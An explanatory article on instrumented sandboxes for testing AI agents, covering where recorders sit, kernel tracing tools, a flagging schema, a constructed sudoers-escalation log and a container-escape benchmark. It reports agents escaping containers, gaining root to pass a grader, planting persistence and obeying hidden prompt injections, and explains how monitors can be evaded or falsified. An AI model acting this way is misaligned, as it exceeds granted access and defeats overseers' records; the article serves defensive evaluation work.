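# Instrumented sandboxes: recording privilege, network and resource changes while AI agents are tested

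## What an instrumented sandbox is and what it records

An instrumented sandbox is an isolated computer environment that lets an AI agent work on a task and records what the agent changes. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), to take actions as well as answer questions. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups test agents in these environments. The isolation protects real systems from errors and attacks. The recording provides evidence about behavior that a final score leaves out, especially whether the agent took permissions, network access or computing power that the task didn't give it.

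Suppose testers give an agent a shell on a Linux machine and tell it to make a software project pass its tests. Half an hour later the tests pass, and the agent reports that it fixed a version conflict. It may have edited one line, or it may have installed four packages, switched to the administrator account, contacted a server abroad and left behind a job that starts every night. A grader that only runs the tests gives both runs the same mark (a run is one attempt by one agent at one task). The testers need a record of the changes to tell the two runs apart.

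The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, maintains Inspect, an open-source framework for such tests. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes isolation along three axes: which tools the model may use, how strongly the set-up protects the host machine, and what the model can reach over the network. Each setting also limits what the sandbox can record. An agent with no network route cannot make an outbound connection, so an empty connection log from that run is not evidence that the agent chose not to connect.

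### The machinery

The kernel is the core program of an operating system, with direct control of the processor, memory, disks and network card. Other programs have to ask the kernel for access to these through system calls, such as requests to open a file, start a process or connect to an address. Bayer, Moser and colleagues (2006), in *Dynamic analysis of malicious code*, concluded that a Windows program's requests to the operating system are a sensible place to monitor it, because an ordinary program cannot touch a physical device directly. On Linux, the kernel allows the administrator account, called root, to do almost anything.

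A container is an isolated set of processes that shares its host's kernel; Docker is the best-known software for making them. Containers start quickly and use few resources, but a flaw in the shared kernel or a careless setting can expose the host's files or processes to a program inside, which testers call a container escape. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel that runs on a software layer called the virtual machine monitor. Its boundary is stronger because a program that takes over the simulated kernel must still get past the monitor.

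A proxy is a server that relays traffic between the sandbox and the outside, and can log or refuse each request. Capture-the-flag tasks come from computer-security contests, where someone hides a string of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a system, and contestants prove they succeeded by producing the flag. This makes scoring easy, but the flag doesn't show how the contestant got it.

### Five kinds of change

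The changes that concern testers most fall into five kinds. All of them have innocent uses, as the software project shows.

| Change | Harmless instance | Worrying instance |
|---|---|---|
| Permission escalation: a process gains rights it did not start with | The agent becomes root, as the task allows, to install a missing compiler | The agent becomes root through a flaw and opens the file with the grader's answers |
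| Process spawning: one program starts others | The build starts eight compilers at once | The agent starts a hidden background process that goes on working after it reports the task done |
| Outbound connection: a program contacts a machine outside the sandbox | The agent downloads a library from a public package index | The agent sends the project's stored passwords to an unknown server |
| Persistence mechanism: a change that keeps access or code alive after the run ends | A nightly job backs up the database that the task asked for | A nightly job reopens a connection to a stranger's machine |
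| Compute acquisition: the agent obtains processing power | The agent rents a second cloud machine because the task calls for a test on two | The agent rents a machine, or takes over idle graphics processors, for work unrelated to the task |

In several rows, the log entry could be nearly the same on both sides. For example, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLoupe* that writing to the system's schedule file is benign or malicious only relative to the request that prompted it.

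A second kind of record may not help unless it is interpreted together with the first. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that sets out to tidy up a program, reads a web page with hidden instructions and plants a backdoor instead. A transcript monitor, which covers the model's messages, its tool calls and their outputs, might show a script that ran successfully. The system trace, which records operating system events involving processes, files, permissions and connections, shows a shell writing to a file. Neither entry looks wrong by itself, so the paper proposes joining the two streams and interpreting them together.

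Even then, intent is hard to establish, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced the command. It is easier to establish whether the task allowed the change. Escalation means gaining permissions, reach or resources beyond what the task granted. Testers can check for it by comparing the trace with a written list of what was granted, if someone wrote one before the run.

### Where a recorder can sit

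Bao and colleagues give an example that is useful for testing each position. Someone gets an agent to install an hourly scheduled job, and the agent's program then exits. Later the system's scheduler, which is independent of the agent's program, runs the job, and the job connects to an attacker's machine.

Tools that log at the transcript level capture the request and, usually, the tool call that installed the job. They miss everything after that, because the scheduler runs the job without going through the agent's software. They also miss much of what happens during the run. If the agent starts a script, the transcript holds the command and whatever the script printed, but not any file access the script didn't print.

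Whether the agent can reach the transcript depends on where the loop runs. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of Inspect's documentation, tool calls execute in the main evaluation process, while the shell commands they issue run in the isolated environment. An agent confined to that environment therefore cannot simply edit its transcript, though AISI lists injection attacks against Inspect's own code as a future risk. A subtler weakness is that the agent writes much of the transcript itself and chooses what its commands print.

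A logging program in the same container as the agent can list processes, compare files before and after, and keep a command history, in terms a person can read. It would catch the new schedule entry, and also the job if the sandbox were still running an hour later. But the agent may be able to stop or edit the logger. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes escape tests in which the agent has root inside the container for most tasks, which is enough to interfere with an ordinary logger there.

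Intrusion-detection researchers studied this trade-off long before language models. In *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, Garfinkel and Rosenblum observed that a detector running on the monitored machine can observe it in detail, but is often compromised along with it. An attacker can then easily keep the detector from registering activity, and it may even report misleading data. An in-sandbox log is therefore good evidence about an agent that makes honest mistakes, but weak evidence about one with a motive to hide something, unless a copy of each event leaves the sandbox as it happens.

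**The host kernel.** Containers share the host's kernel, so a recorder attached there can capture process starts, file accesses and connections from all of them. AgentSight and AgentLoupe both work this way. The agent cannot reach such a recorder by ordinary means. *A Survey on Automated Dynamic Malware-Analysis Techniques and Tools* (Egele, Scholte and colleagues, 2012) explains, for malware, that a program cannot access an analysis component running at a higher privilege level than its own. This protection no longer holds if the agent gains kernel-level privileges. *Agent-Warden* (2026), another kernel-based recorder for agents, assumes that this has not happened and that the kernel is trustworthy at the outset. A successful kernel exploit would break that assumption, and it is among the events a tester would most want to record.

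A kernel recorder's filter also affects what it captures. To keep the volume of data manageable, AgentSight passes on only events from the agent's process and its descendants. The scheduler that runs the delayed job is not a descendant, so the trace omits the job. Bao and colleagues built AgentLoupe to capture such activity.

Activity inside a virtual machine is even harder to record from the host. The guest has its own kernel, so the host's kernel no longer handles the guest's system calls, and the whole machine looks like one busy program. Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed putting the detector in the virtual machine monitor, which can inspect the guest's entire memory and processor state while staying out of the guest's reach. The detector then has to reconstruct files and processes from memory pages and registers, using knowledge of how the guest's operating system arranges its data. An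 intruder who rearranges that data can mislead it. Moving from a container to a virtual machine therefore gives stronger isolation but a poorer record of what happens inside, unless the testers also put a recorder in the guest or the monitor.

A firewall or proxy at the **network boundary**, outside the sandbox, logs egress, meaning traffic that leaves the sandbox directly or through a permitted service. It would log the time and destination of the scheduled job's connection. It captures contents only where the proxy can decrypt them, and it misses events inside the machine, such as a process becoming root, because they send no packets. Suspicious traffic through a permitted service is also hard to spot, because a log entry for the package index looks routine whatever the request carries.

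An agent with root access inside the sandbox has no direct control over this log. But the boundary is still software, which has flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models in internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure and gained internet access. Garfinkel and Rosenblum also noted that when a network detector crashes or is overwhelmed by traffic, it usually fails open, so traffic continues unmonitored.

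**The cloud control system.** Cloud providers let customers create machines, storage and access keys by sending requests to a control service, and the provider can log each request with the credential used to make it. This log is the most direct record of an agent acquiring compute, at least when the agent rents a machine through the account. If the agent instead runs an unrelated job on a graphics processor the sandbox already has, it makes no such request, and only a system trace or a usage meter would show the job. The log would not show the scheduled job either. Whether the agent can tamper with the log depends on which credentials it can get. An agent that finds an administrator's key might be able to change the logging, which is a reason to send the logs to a separate account that no key in the sandbox can open.

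Timing matters at all these positions. Testers commonly delete a sandbox when the run ends. A job the agent scheduled for the next hour may then never start, so no connection appears at the boundary and the only sign of persistence is a changed file. To count persistence attempts, testers have to record the change when the agent makes it or keep the sandbox running long enough for the job to start.

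### The malware sandbox

Most of these difficulties predate AI agents. Anti-virus companies in the 2000s received thousands of unknown programs a day, far too many to analyze by hand, so researchers built systems that ran each suspect program in isolation and listed what it did.

TTAnalyze, an early instrumented sandbox by Bayer and colleagues, ran a program in a complete Windows XP system inside an emulator (software that imitates the processor instruction by instruction) and logged the program's requests to the operating system. Its report had headings for file activity, changes to the Windows registry, system services, processes and network traffic. That is close to the list for agents, but it leaves out compute acquisition because a program in an emulated PC had no cloud account to spend from.

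Bayer and colleagues ran TTAnalyze on ten common malware samples and compared its output with an anti-virus company's written descriptions. The two matched fully for four samples. They differed for three, and manual checks supported the tool's results. For the other three, the tool missed registry entries because it followed only the malware's own process, and a standard Windows process had created the entries on the malware's behalf. Bayer and colleagues noted that the tool could have followed more processes. The scheduler problem, twenty years later, has the same cause, since a recorder that attributes changes by following one program misses those the program makes through another.

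Malware analysts also learned that a sandbox can suppress the behaviour it is meant to record. Egele and colleagues give the example of a worm that sends spam. Without network access, the worm cannot look up a mail server's address, so it never tries to send anything and the report omits its main function. If it has full access, it takes part in a real spam campaign. Analysts compromised by either simulating common internet services inside the sandbox or allowing a filtered, closely watched connection. On a simulated network, a program that needs commands from its operator will probably stay dormant.

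Some malware checks for signs of an analysis environment and hides its usual behavior if it finds them. The counterpart for agents is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A language model can notice anything odd in its surroundings, without the specific checks that a malware author has to write in advance. In both cases, the sandbox's record can omit what the malware or agent would do outside the test.

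Testing an agent differs from analyzing malware in two ways. An analyst who runs a suspect program can treat most of what it does as suspect, but an agent's testers give it a shell on purpose, and many of the actions in the trace are part of its task. Agents are also less repeatable. Malware analysts restore a clean snapshot before each run so that results are comparable, but Bao and colleagues stress that the same request to an agent expands into a different set of system actions each time. A trace that shows no problems is therefore evidence about that run only.

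### From containment theory to the o1 episode

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, applied this security tradition to AI when few AI systems needed containing. They treated containment as a temporary way to test artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability at most cognitive tasks, safely while other safety methods matured. They split the problem into seven parts: threat modelling, the trade-off between security and usability, concrete mechanisms, sensitive information, human factors, tripwires, and graceful degradation, meaning layers of dissimilar defences so that one bug does not defeat them all.

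Babcock and colleagues' scale of containment is still useful. Heavy containment accepts crippling restrictions in exchange for near-certainty, such as limiting the system's output to a few yes-or-no answers. Medium containment adds modest burdens, such as independent supervision in real time. Light containment covers whatever researchers will tolerate without complaint, such as virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. The standard tools for testing agents in 2026 therefore provide light containment. Babcock and colleagues thought light measures were unlikely to hold a superintelligent system, and every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years.

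They also argue that unplugging the network cable is not enough, because it does not protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring systems, or hardware that the AI might modify in order to persist. For example, logs can still be falsified on a disconnected machine.

The guidelines define a tripwire as a monitor that shuts the system down when it detects an anomaly. A technical tripwire reacts to execution, such as code running where it should not, and a semantic tripwire reacts to the content of the system's plans. The guidelines considered semantic tripwires not yet feasible because nobody knew what the algorithms would look like. Language models have changed that in part, since an agent's transcript contains plans in readable text, though those plans may not be reliable. The guidelines' warning that people may ignore or switch off a tripwire that seems to give false alarms has held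 up best. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity in its network, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

The guidelines contained no experiments, but OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 (the developer's published account of the model and its tests) provided a concrete case. In Marchand and colleagues' retelling, o1 was working on a capture-the-flag task when it scanned the network and found that a misconfiguration had exposed Docker's control service on the evaluation host. The model used the service to start containers and read protected files, without needing to break the container software. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that such misconfigurations arise easily in improvised test set-ups.

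The episode shows how a recorder's location affects what it captures. A transcript would include the scan and the requests to Docker. A logger inside the original container would record an outgoing connection but not the new containers, which the Docker service starts elsewhere on the host. A recorder in the host's kernel would capture the new containers, but as descendants of Docker rather than of the agent's shell, so a filter on the agent's descendants would drop them. A firewall between the host and the internet would probably record nothing, because the traffic had no reason to leave the host. If the agent submitted the flag, the attempt would score as a success.

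All of this is now dated, because the agents being tested in 2026 are far more capable than o1. Marchand and colleagues built a public benchmark of 18 container escapes and had to revise their paper within two months of publication, because a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had saturated the benchmark. The July incident at OpenAI, like the o1 episode, began in a cybersecurity evaluation, and it ended inside another company's systems.

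## Tracing processes, files and connections from the kernel: AgentSight and later tools

A transcript does not show what an agent's scripts and child processes do unless they print it. Several research groups have tried to fill this gap by recording system events from the host's kernel and matching them to the agent's exchanges with its model.

Matching kernel events to agent actions is the hard part. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) points out that a command in a transcript does not prove that the process ran, and that seeing a process open a connection does not show which agent or tool call caused it. When two agents run on one machine, a careless match can attribute one agent's actions to the other.

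### How AgentSight joins the two records

AgentSight, released in August 2025, uses eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), a part of Linux that lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel. Each program attaches to a hook, a particular point in the code, and runs whenever execution reaches it, such as each time a process opens a file. The kernel loads a program only if its verifier can establish that the program will finish and access only valid memory. The programs store data between events in tables called maps and pass records to ordinary software through a ring buffer, a queue of fixed size. Traditional kernel modules can record the same data without these checks, but *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) notes that a badly written module can crash the whole machine.

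Zheng and colleagues use these hooks to collect two streams of data. The first is the agent's conversation with its model, which is normally encrypted in transit. AgentSight attaches to the functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL that programs call to send and receive data, so it copies each prompt just before encryption and each reply just after decryption. Testers don't have to modify the agent, but software that uses a different encryption library needs its own hook. The second stream lists the processes started, files opened and connections made by the agent's process and its descendants.

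A program outside the kernel then links system events to model replies using three signals: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and whether its arguments match text in the reply. Suppose a reply contains an instruction to run the tests in a file called parser.py, and a moment later a process descended from the agent starts Python with parser.py among its arguments. All three signals match, so AgentSight attaches the event to that reply. A second language model then checks the linked trace for actions that don't fit the agent's assignment and returns an explanation with a confidence score.

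Timing and matching text are good clues to what caused what, but a command that waits a minute before acting falls outside the time window, and two tool calls that start the same compiler on the same file look alike. Zheng and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the three signals together "definitively establish" causation.

The design works most simply when the agent's loop and its commands run in one process tree on one machine. In Inspect, the loop runs outside the sandbox and Docker starts each command for it, so a filter that follows the loop's descendants would miss the commands. Testers can filter by container instead. Linux places each container's processes in a control group, and recent kernels let some eBPF programs attach to a single group. In a test by Houssel and colleagues that started 50,000 short processes, attaching to a single group used 0.45% more processor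 time, compared with 0.85% for a program that ran on every event and checked which container it came from. A container filter also captures processes that the agent reaches but did not start, which matters in the OpenAI case below.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight in three case studies. In one, they told a coding agent to download and build a C project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent obeyed the prompt, read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model reported an attack with high confidence because the actions made no sense as part of a build. In another, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, six agents worked on one code repository, and a trace of 3,153 merged events showed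 that they lost time to locked files. The paper gives no detection rate over repeated attacks and no count of false alarms on normal runs.

The AgentSight paper also reports timings for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks, with three runs per condition. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time for reading a repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%. The overhead is clearly low, but the exact figures are uncertain because the 4.9% amounts to 1.1 seconds, and a model's response time can easily vary by that much between runs.

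### Labels that stay on files

AgentSight misses the delayed job from the previous section because the system's scheduler, which starts the job, is not a descendant of the agent's process. Two tools from autumn 2026 address this by labeling the files an agent writes, so the link to the agent remains after its process has ended.

Agent-Warden, from September, uses a simple mark that means "connected with the agent". It spreads by four rules:

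1. A new process inherits its parent's mark.
2. A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
3. An unmarked process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
4. When a marked child process exits, its parent becomes marked as well.

The mark belongs to the inode, the kernel's internal record of a file, so renaming the file doesn't remove it. The fourth rule deliberately marks the parent even if the parent never used anything the child produced, because otherwise an agent's short-lived helper processes could drop out of the chain.

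In *Agent-Warden*'s main test, an agent starts a script, which writes a temporary file and has it renamed. A monitoring program that the agent did not start then reads the file. The researchers ran this 30 times on each of two kinds of processor with each of two methods of storing the marks, and Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs. Langfuse, a popular tool that records what an agent's own software reports, did not trace the chain past the renamed file. Agent-Warden's result shows that its rules work as designed. But the researchers had scripted the chain and knew which links to look for, so the test gives little evidence of how many links the tool would miss in an unscripted run.

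In a separate stress test that repeated a cycle of process and file operations 1,000 times, Agent-Warden increased the running time by between 0.2% and 3.5%. It does not yet record network events, and it misses some ways of reading and writing files, such as mapping a file into memory. The marks also disappear when the machine reboots or runs short of memory and discards its cached inodes, so a job scheduled for next week could run after the mark connecting it to the agent is gone.

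AgentLoupe, published in October, uses numbered labels instead of a single mark. When its kernel program detects a new prompt being sent to the model, it assigns a new number to the sending thread. The number then passes to child processes, to files they write, to programs that later open those files, and across network sockets. An investigator who finds a suspicious connection can use its number to trace it back to the prompt that led to it.

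Labels of this kind tend to spread until everything on the machine carries one. Bao and colleagues limit this by giving each independent prompt a new number that points to the old one. Without that rule, an agent that opened a tainted file in the morning would carry the resulting label all day, and the trace would join unrelated work into one chain.

Bao and colleagues tried AgentLoupe on two attacks. For the delayed job, it gathered 165 log entries and traced the eventual network connection back to the request that had prompted the job. In the other attack, one session planted an instruction in AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance, and a later session followed it after an ordinary user request. AgentLoupe's 126-entry trace linked the two sessions through the file. Bao and colleagues argue convincingly from AgentSight's design that it would have missed both links, but they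 leave a side-by-side test to future work. They also haven't measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread.

The running-time comparison used five runs per task on one machine. AgentLoupe added 4.5% to the time for reading a repository, 8.0% for writing code and 7.7% for compiling, while AgentSight added 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on the same tasks. Switching off label-passing eliminated AgentLoupe's slowdown on the compiling task, so the labels cause nearly all of that slowdown. An 8% slowdown is reasonable for a safety test, where a complete record matters more than speed.

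Testers who can't load programs into the kernel sometimes poll instead, listing the running processes every fraction of a second. Wong and Chen tested this with a child process that lived about 16 milliseconds. A recorder that polled every 20 milliseconds caught it in 18 of 30 runs, and polling every 500 milliseconds never caught it. Their polling recorder also slowed three workloads heavy in files and processes, adding between 62% and 409% to their running time. An eBPF hook runs at the moment a process starts, so it can detect even short-lived processes.

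### A schema for the five kinds of change

None of these tools has a fixed rule for deciding whether an agent has exceeded its task. AgentSight and AgentLoupe use a second language model to judge this, and Agent-Warden only reconstructs the chain of events. A model can interpret unusual traces, but testers who want to count escalation across thousands of runs also need rules that give the same answer every time.

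A usable schema starts with fields that every event shares:

- the run, the container, and the time of the event;
- a sequence number, so that a gap reveals lost events;
- the process, its parent, its program file and its user account;
- the recorder that produced the entry;
- whether the operation succeeded or the system refused it;
- the tool call that led to it, if known, and how firmly the evidence supports that link.

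Agent-Warden updates its marks only after an operation succeeds. That keeps its chains accurate, but they would omit an agent's five failed attempts to become root, which a tester would want to know about. Wong and Chen offer a usable scale for the strength of a link. A system call that the recorder tied to a specific process ranks highest, followed by a process caught by polling, a file change with no known source, and a link that the software guessed. Their tool guesses only when exactly one process fits the command, but the guess can still be wrong, because if the recorder missed the true process, a similar one may be the only candidate left.

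The table below gives the additional fields, baseline and rule for each kind of change. It is an illustration based on what these tools can record, and nobody has measured the rules' error rates.

| Change | Extra fields | Baseline | Raise a flag when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission escalation | Account and special rights before and after; any file that controls rights, with its old and new contents | The accounts and rights that the task grants, written down before the run | A process holds or gains rights outside the grant, uses them on another account's process or files, or changes a file that controls rights |
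| Process spawning | Program file and its hash; arguments; start and end times | Process trees from reference runs of the same task | A process outlives the agent's final answer without the task calling for it, or runs a program that neither the image nor the task's own work explains |
| Outbound connection | Destination name, address and port; bytes sent and received | A list of permitted hosts, with normal traffic for each | The agent tries a host off the list, or sends a permitted host far more data than reference runs did |
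| Persistence mechanism | What changed (account, key, service, scheduled job, startup file); what will trigger it and when | A snapshot of all such items before the run | An item outside the grant is new or different at the end, or runs later |
| Compute acquisition | Processor, graphics and memory use per process; requests for new machines and the credential used | The task's quota, plus usage over several reference runs | The agent requests or uses a machine outside the quota, or heavy use continues when no tool call explains it |

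Applying the rule for permissions requires a record of user account changes, which most of these tools don't provide. None of the three papers lists these changes among the events it captures. An eBPF program can record them, but testers would have to add the hook themselves.

Compute needs the most careful baseline. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured coding agents on 144 software tasks and found that processor use averaged only 13.2% of one core with one model and 7.6% with another. The agent software needed a steady 185 megabytes or so of memory. Tests and installations caused bursts lasting a second or two, and in the most extreme task peak memory reached 15.4 times the average. Peak memory ranged from 197 megabytes to about 4 gigabytes across tasks. A fixed memory limit would either flag legitimate scientific software or miss a small program running where it shouldn't.

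Sustained use is a better signal than a peak, but it isn't always reliable either. One of the two models ran on the test machine and kept the processor busy between tool calls just by producing text. Testers should therefore run the model on another machine or subtract its processor use.

### A worked example: the post with the wrong time

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 on the Hugging Face incident briefly describes an earlier training run that is useful for trying out the schema. OpenAI had told an agent to publish a post on a social media site hosted inside the environment, with an updated time of 12:00 on April 22, 2025. The interface had no way to set a time. The agent explored the environment and found that its browser ran with root privileges. It used the browser to overwrite the system's rules on who may act as root, which gave it root access. It then got into a relevant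 process and changed the time. The training system gave it a positive reward.

OpenAI describes the episode in a few sentences and gives no system trace. The log below is a **constructed example**, with invented times, process numbers and account names, that shows how the schema would apply to such a run.

| No. | Time | Source | Process and account | Event | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10:00:00 | Snapshot | 88, browser, root | Already running at the start | Permission: root not in grant |
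| 1 | 10:02:40 | Transcript | – | Agent finds no control for the time | – |
| 2 | 10:05:18 | Kernel | 412, shell, "agent" | Lists processes and their owners | – |
| 3 | 10:09:02 | Kernel | 88, browser, root | Overwrites the rules in /etc/sudoers.d | Permission: control file changed |
| 4 | 10:09:30 | Kernel | 530, child of 412 | Account changes from "agent" to root | Permission: root not in grant |
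| 5 | 10:09:55 | Kernel | 530, root | Accesses process 301, the site's server | Permission: another account's process |
| 6 | 10:10:20 | Transcript | – | Agent reports that the time is set | – |
| 7 | 10:10:21 | Grader | – | Time matches the instruction: pass | – |
| 8 | 10:10:25 | Snapshot | – | /etc/sudoers.d differs from the start | Persistence: item outside grant |

Line 0 shows that the browser had root from the start of the run, so a rule that looked only for processes gaining rights would have missed it. This was the easiest problem in the log to find, because comparing the environment with the written grant would have exposed it before the agent ran.

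The recorders would have differed widely on the rest.

OpenAI found the episode in a later review of the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), so the transcript evidently contained enough to reconstruct it. By then the reward had reinforced the behavior. A flag at line 3 could have stopped the run or withheld the reward. OpenAI also found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the model responsible for most of the Hugging Face activity.

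A logger inside the sandbox could have captured lines 3 to 5, but the agent controlled a root browser before line 3 and could have altered the log from then on. OpenAI doesn't say that the agent tried to.

A recorder in the kernel could have captured the same lines from a safer position, if its filter let them through. If the environment had started the browser before the agent's shell, a filter that kept only the shell's descendants would drop line 3, and the trace would show an ordinary process becoming root for no apparent reason. Agent-Warden's marks travel through files and child processes, so the browser would carry one only if it had read something the agent wrote. AgentLoupe also passes labels across sockets, so it might link the browser to the agent if the program that sent the browser its instructions ran on the same kernel. Recording the whole container avoids the problem but produces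 more events to sort through.

A firewall at the edge of the sandbox would have recorded nothing, because the site was local. A cloud account's log would also have been empty, because the agent rented no machine. The grader at line 7 received a correct time and passed the run.

### Where kernel traces fall short

The example assumes a container. If the agent worked in a virtual machine, the events in lines 3 to 5 would not be visible from the host. The system described in *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) trades this visibility for a strong record of what crosses the virtual machine's boundary. Each job runs in a small virtual machine with no network card. Commands from the host, outgoing connections and finished file changes all pass through channels on the host, where a separate program approves and signs each one. The agent cannot reach that program, so it cannot rewrite the record.

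Ghosh, who developed the system, says it does not record the processes a command starts inside the machine unless they use one of those channels, so it would have recorded little of the timestamp run. Files outside the project folder exist only in the virtual machine's memory and are lost when the job ends, so the altered root rules would not have appeared among the returned changes. A verified record from such a system covers only what crossed the boundary, and can therefore miss much of an agent's privilege escalation inside the machine.

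A kernel recorder inside the virtual machine would restore the detail, but an agent with root access there could switch it off. Storing a checksum beside the log doesn't help much because, as Wong and Chen warn, an agent that can write to both can change both. Copying each event out of the virtual machine as it happens is safer, especially if testers treat a sudden stop in events as a warning sign. OpenAI's plan after the incident combines virtual machines with additional host-level sensors for privilege escalation, and the value of those sensors will depend on whether they sit inside or outside the virtual machine.

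Even an intact recorder can lose events if the kernel fills the ring buffer faster than the receiving program can empty it. Houssel and colleagues tested five research systems on bursts of 50,000 connections, files or processes. The four that build a graph of causes and effects lost between 90% and 100% of their events in most workloads. The fifth, eAudit, monitored the most system calls and lost none, largely because it writes out a raw stream and leaves building the graph for later. Those bursts are much heavier than a typical agent's work, so losses in ordinary runs should be smaller. But the papers on AgentSight, Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe report running times and not lost events, so readers can't check this.

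The monitored program can itself cause the recorder to lose events. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) tested recorders against a process that generates system calls as fast as it can. Sysdig, a widely used recorder, dropped about a third of the events on a machine with one processor core and more than 98% on a machine with 32, where the process could produce events far faster than the recorder could handle them. An agent could cause similar losses unintentionally by running a large parallel build, which also creates a flood of events. Testers should treat a run with gaps in its sequence numbers as incomplete and shouldn't report it as clean.

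The recorded events can also contain false details. Many system calls receive a pointer to data in the program's own memory, such as a file name or network address. The program may be able to change that data after the recorder copies it and before the kernel uses it, so that the trace names the wrong file. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in a recent Linux version (69%) take at least one such pointer. They recommend hooks at the kernel's later security checks, which run after the kernel has made its own copy. AgentSight and AgentLoupe both record at the system calls, so a sufficiently capable agent could in principle falsify parts of their traces.

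Most testers will first encounter false alarms from ordinary software installation. In the AgentCgroup measurements, installing packages took about 10% of the time that agents spent running shell commands. A single installation may run as root, start dozens of processes, contact several servers and register a service that starts with the machine. These actions fall under four of the five rows in the schema, even when the agent has done nothing wrong. Repeated commands would also cause false alarms. In 85% of tasks with one model and 97% with the other, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, so a simple rule based on the number of processes would trigger constantly.

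Installing the same version of a package in a clean copy of the sandbox shows which changes the installation normally makes, so that only differences in the agent's run are flagged. This is safer than ignoring everything the package installer does, because packages can run their own scripts during installation and an agent can write a package. The comparison works for the common packages a test is likely to need, but somebody still has to read the trace for anything unusual.

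## Testing for container escape: SandboxEscapeBench

SandboxEscapeBench, by Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and AISI, is a benchmark of 18 container escape tests. Testers tell an agent to get out of its container, then check whether it did. They don't have to decide whether the agent went beyond its task, as someone reading a system trace would. The scoring is simple and hard to dispute, but it leaves out much of what a recorder could capture.

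### A container inside a virtual machine

An agent that escapes from an ordinary test container lands on the machine that runs the test. SandboxEscapeBench therefore runs the container inside a virtual machine. For each run, Inspect creates the virtual machine and starts the container, which has a weakness that the researchers planted. Inspect stays outside both layers and passes the agent's commands through the virtual machine into the container. The flag is in a text file on the virtual machine's disk, where a process in the container shouldn't be able to read it. An agent that escapes the container can read the flag but is still inside the virtual machine.

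The container shares the virtual machine's kernel, so a task about a kernel flaw needs a virtual machine whose kernel has that flaw. An agent that exploits the flaw can take over the whole virtual machine, and then only the virtual machine monitor separates the agent from the real host.

The agent gets a shell, the usual command-line tools and a network connection to both the virtual machine and the internet, but no search tool. Its instructions describe a game set by a security company, give the flag's location and state that the agent is "permitted to do anything necessary to complete the challenge", but don't identify the container's weakness. The only limit on a run is a cap on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Marchand and colleagues also assume that nobody is monitoring or logging the agent's activity, so it has no reason to hide what it does. A run succeeds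 if the agent submits exactly the right string.

### The 18 tasks

Security researchers had already documented every planted weakness, so no task requires the agent to discover a new one. Four tasks involve orchestration software such as Kubernetes, which starts and manages containers across many machines. The weaknesses in these tasks include an account with more rights than it needs and an internal service that the container can reach but should not.

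Eight tasks concern the runtime, the software that creates and runs each container. Most of these are configuration mistakes, such as giving a container far too many special rights or exposing a Docker control service, the mistake o1 found. Two are published bugs in the runtime itself. Five of the six kernel tasks rely on published flaws, and in the sixth, the container can interfere with the virtual machine's other processes. The benchmark omits flaws in particular applications, because testing them would reveal little about containers, and attacks on hardware, because they need special equipment.

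Each task has a difficulty rating from 1 to 5, based on an estimate of how long a security professional who knows about container escapes would need. Nobody timed a person on the tasks. The three tasks at level 1 should take under ten minutes, and the three at level 5 one to two hours. A single expert rated the tasks for the first version of the paper. For the revised version, two more experts rated them without seeing the first expert's ratings. Agreement among the three was 0.816 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The first expert gave the same rating as the second on 11 of the 18 tasks and the same as the third on 10, and no two experts differed by more than two levels on any task. The ratings are good enough to separate easy tasks from hard ones, but not to separate level 3 from level 4 with much confidence.

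An unsolvable task would make every agent look safe. To rule this out, Marchand and colleagues wrote a script for each task that exploits the planted weakness and retrieves the flag, then ran a version of the task in which the model is given the script. A success there shows that an agent can reach the flag and that the scorer registers it.

### What the models achieved

In the first round, nine models made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both solved every task at levels 1 and 2, and each succeeded in 40% of runs at level 3. The paper's text reports no success for either at levels 4 and 5. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeding in 18% of runs and GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. Many runs cost about a dollar.

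Both models that scored 0.40 at level 3 solved the same three of the seven tasks in at least four runs out of five and never solved the other four, so the score isn't their chance of solving a typical task. The average depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose, and the paper's confidence intervals understate this because they pool runs across tasks as if they were interchangeable.

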